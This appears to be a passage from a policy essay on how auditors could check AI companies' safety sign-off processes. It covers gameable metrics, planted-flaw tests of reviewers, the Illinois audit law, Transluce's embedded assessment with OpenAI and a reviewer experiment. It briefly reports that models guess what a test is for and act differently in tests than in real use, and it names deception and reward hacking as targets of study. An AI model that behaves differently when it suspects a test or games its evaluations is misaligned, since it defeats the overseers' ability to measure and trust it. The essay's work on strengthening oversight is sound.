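| Measure | How staff could improve the number | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that changed a plan | Builders ask for more than they want; reviewers attach trivial conditions | The plan before reviewers saw it, and whether the change reduced a risk |
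| Time between receiving the evidence and deciding | Builders send a thin file early and the important results on the last day | When the last important result arrived |
| Dissents answered | Managers reply "noted", or discourage people from dissenting | Whether the objector thinks the reply dealt with her point |
| Conditions met on time | Reviewers set easy conditions; managers move the deadlines | The original deadline, and proof that someone did the work |
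| Forecast accuracy | Reviewers choose questions with obvious answers | Who wrote the questions, and whether a simple guess would have done as well |

A low share of changed plans can mean that reviewers approve whatever they get, or that builders fix problems beforehand because they expect reviewers to find them, as a good process should make them do. To distinguish the two, the auditor could ask builders what they changed in the month before each review. The number of reviews is also small. If a company holds 12 in a year and none changes a plan, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a process that changes plans up to 26% of the time.

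More time isn't always better. OpenAI's one-day turnaround on Astra's cyber capabilities was sensible because its conclusion called for caution. An auditor should worry much more about a fast approval after bad news. She could compare how long reviewers spend on files with alarming results and on files without any. If both take two days, the reviewers may not be reading closely.

California requires monthly updates to employees who report dangers, and Illinois will too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is a minimum standard for answering dissents, but a month is far too long if the release is next week. The percentage of dissents answered can also rise because employees are discouraged from dissenting. For example, a company might answer 11 of 14 dissents one year, dismiss a prominent objector, then receive only two dissents the next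 year, answer both and report 100%.

Some conditions matter much more than others. A company that meets 38 of 40 on time scores 95%, but one of the two it missed might be the new test of the malware filter. When reviewers approve a release, they should mark the conditions without which they would have refused, and the auditor should count those separately.

OpenAI already makes some forecasts that an auditor could check. Before a release, it uses a method called Deployment Simulation to estimate how often a model will behave in undesired ways. OpenAI reports that the method improved its estimates for several GPT-5-series models and that it has used the findings in deployment decisions. An auditor could compare each estimate with the rate that OpenAI measured after the release, and could use the Brier score to assess the reviewers' own probabilities.

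A reviewer should check both whether the tests rank models correctly and whether they accurately predict how often models misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves guessing what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching. But the models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test could help a reviewer decide which of two models is safer but mislead her about how often either will ignore a warning.

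### Files with planted flaws

Even together, the five measures can't show how many problems the reviewers missed. To find out, an auditor can give the reviewers a file with known flaws and count how many they find, as researchers have done with reviewers at medical journals.

She might start by planting ten flaws in the file of an old release. One table could contain results from an earlier version of the model. Another could leave out the runs that crashed. The file might show that the monitoring system was off for three days of a ten-day test, or that nobody had met a condition of the previous approval. She would give the board's safety committee a sealed list of the flaws beforehand, so that nobody could argue later about what counted.

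Reviewers should know that a few files each year are tests, but not which ones. Airport screeners work under a similar system, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The coordinator has to know which files are tests, so that no decision about a real model depends on a test file.

Suppose the reviewers find eight of the ten flaws. Their observed success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. If their true rate were 44%, they would find eight or more about one time in 40, and if it were 97%, they would find eight or fewer about as rarely. The auditor needs many more flaws to estimate the rate precisely.

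| Flaws found | Compatible true rates, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Even these ranges are too narrow if all the flaws are in one file, because a reviewer who is tired that afternoon may miss several for the same reason. The auditor learns more from ten flaws spread across five files than from ten in one. A company that found six of ten last year and eight of ten this year has little evidence that its reviews improved, since the difference could easily be chance. For the same reason, the auditor should report results for the whole group of reviewers, and no reviewer should lose a bonus over two missed flaws.

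The auditor must also count false alarms. If one reviewer finds eight flaws and raises three mistaken objections, and another finds nine but raises 25, the first is probably more useful, because builders will soon stop taking the second seriously. Some test files should contain no planted flaws. But the auditor must read each unexpected objection before calling it mistaken, since old files have real flaws too.

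A more basic weakness of planted flaws is that somebody had to think of them, so a reviewer who finds every familiar mistake may still miss a new kind of danger. The auditor can learn a little about unplanted flaws by having two people review the same real file separately. Suppose the first finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If she also found about half of all the problems in the file, there are about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will usually be too low here, because both reviewers tend to notice the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones.

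If reviewers use AI agents to read long files, the auditor should test the agents too. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, who used such agents to investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that their analyses often lacked key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. A reviewer with such an agent might find fewer flaws than she would alone, particularly if she trusts its summary and doesn't read the original file.

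### Who should do the auditing

The auditor needs access to everything the reviewers see, but she shouldn't work for anyone whose decisions she is checking. Most large companies already have an internal audit department, which examines the company's controls and reports directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies the idea to AI developers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking how these companies govern themselves or whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. Most outside assessments covered particular models and safeguards.

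They distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as monitoring and security), and of governance, which includes release approvals and the power to override them. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt developers' work the least, since they mainly need interviews and documents. Their findings also stay valid the longest. But a company can look well governed on paper while its safeguards fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had incident-handling policies and lists of its risks but did not fix known weaknesses that attackers used in 2017. In the invented example, an auditor who only confirmed that all five reviewers had voted would not have discovered that the engineers had reused the test requests.

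A head of internal audit could plan the work, keep the records, and bring in outside specialists to plant flaws in cyber or biology files. Gomez and colleagues think this mix of inside and outside staff offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security. An entirely internal team might seem to be grading its own employer, and an entirely external one would have to take sensitive information out of the company or do without it. Developers have few people who understand both AI safety and auditing, so they may be tempted to move reviewers into the audit team. A reviewer who moves should spend a period away from the controls she helped design.

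The head of internal audit should report to the board's safety committee, which should also hire her, set her pay and approve her yearly plan. The chief executive can see her findings but shouldn't be able to remove her or rewrite her report, because she examines his decisions. The committee could also send the results to embedded evaluators.

Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three of them before a yearly audit found a fault in the process. They suggest adding quick, unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks, after events such as a release without the required safety approvals. Unscheduled timing would suit the planted-flaw tests too, because reviewers who knew when a test was coming would be more careful then. But a safety team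 that spends weeks answering auditors' questions has less time for the next model.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois will be the first American state to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Companies must commission an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine the company's compliance with the law and assess its internal controls for complying.

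The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, contains the most detail. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. An auditor's review therefore has to include safety sign-off.

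The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer has to provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require her to read the material on site and can restrict her notes.

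The auditor's report must explain whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. The lead auditor signs the report, as audit partners do in Britain. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

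This is much more than California or New York requires, since neither makes developers hire an auditor. An auditor could use the assessment of internal controls to ask how many planted flaws the reviewers found, or why the chief executive rejected a condition. But the bill doesn't require her to run such tests or to judge whether a particular release was wise. The developer also writes the framework that she audits it against. If the framework requires only that "senior staff review the assessments", a ten-minute meeting might satisfy it.

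The audit may also not cover how a company handles objections. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering the section of the law on safety frameworks, which matches the wording of the earlier bill. The protections for employees who report dangers are in a different section. If that description is right, an auditor could give a company a clean report without asking whether anyone had responded to objections.

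Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. The ban on payments that depend on results removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could copy the trial's random assignment and repeated measurements, but it would first need enough qualified firms. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, even California still has to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and assessment.

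### Transluce's study of release decisions

A study planned for 2027 may reveal more about actual decisions than the first statutory audits. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the current pilot will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The 2027 study would look at whether anyone acts on the test results.

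OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would see more models, get deeper access to the tests and receive information on how the test results inform release decisions. So far, OpenAI and Transluce only "share the intent" to carry out this assessment.

The study would be most useful if Transluce could take a sample of bad test results and find out who read each one, how soon, and what the company then did differently. Transluce would need to see releases that OpenAI delayed or cancelled as well as those it approved. If it saw only approved models, it might conclude that alarming results never stopped a release when they had stopped several.

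Dated drafts and messages would be much better evidence of whether a test influenced a decision than OpenAI's description of how it normally uses test results. Most companies can describe a sensible process, and reviewers may sincerely remember being influenced by a test when they had already made up their minds. Transluce should therefore ask for the drafts and messages before the study begins.

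Infobae reports that Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its work, though it may accept computing credits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will be able to read the evaluators' full reports and speak to them directly, so it could learn how executives had treated a worrying test even if the public never does. If the pilot's ban on publishing results about internal-only models still applies in 2027, readers will learn least about internal use, where the published approval rules are already thinnest.

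### An experiment with different audiences

Audits and outside studies can show that a review process works badly, but they can't easily show which part to change. A developer needs an experiment to find that out. The main idea from the laboratory research is that people think more carefully when they expect questions from someone whose views they don't know, and the experiment could test whether this holds for people who review AI models.

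The company would prepare three files of similar length and difficulty, each with ten planted flaws, and try them out on a few people to make sure that no file is much easier than the others. It would then ask 24 reviewers to work through all three alone. Before opening each file, a reviewer learns who will question her about it:

- the head of research, who has told everyone that he wants to release the model
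- either a cyber specialist, an embedded evaluator or a director, whom the company will pick at random after she submits her review
- nobody in particular, so that she expects only the usual conversation with her manager

The company would decide at random which audience goes with which file, and in what order. Each reviewer would be compared with herself, so differences in skill between reviewers wouldn't matter much. The interviews must really take place, or reviewers will stop believing the announcements. People who don't know which audience a reviewer expected would then count her false alarms and the flaws she found, counting serious flaws separately. The company would also record how long she took.

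The company should name its main comparison before the test starts, so that it can't make a dozen comparisons and report the one that looks best. The main comparison would be between the head of research and the randomly chosen questioner. If reviewers normally find half of the flaws, a test with 24 reviewers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 200 reviewers, more than any developer is likely to have. Both estimates assume that the differences between a reviewer's scores on two files have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

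Several developers could share the experiment, because invented files needn't contain any company's secrets. If each file takes half a day to review, 24 reviewers would need 36 working days in total, plus a day or so of interviews for each questioner. That is little time for a company that spends months testing a model, though writing good files might take longer than reading them.

If reviewers find more flaws when they don't know who will question them, without raising more false alarms, the company should start choosing questioners at random for real reviews. If they find more flaws but also raise more false alarms, they may only have become more cautious, and the company would have to decide whether the extra caution is worth the delay. They might also spend longer and find nothing more, as happened when the BMJ told reviewers that the public might read their reports. In that case, the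 company could save everyone the time by not adopting the change.

Reviewers would know they were in an experiment, which might make all of them more careful and hide a real difference between audiences. They would also work alone, so the experiment would provide little evidence about meetings. Any benefit might fade as people learn what each questioner likes to ask, so the company should repeat the experiment with new files after six months.
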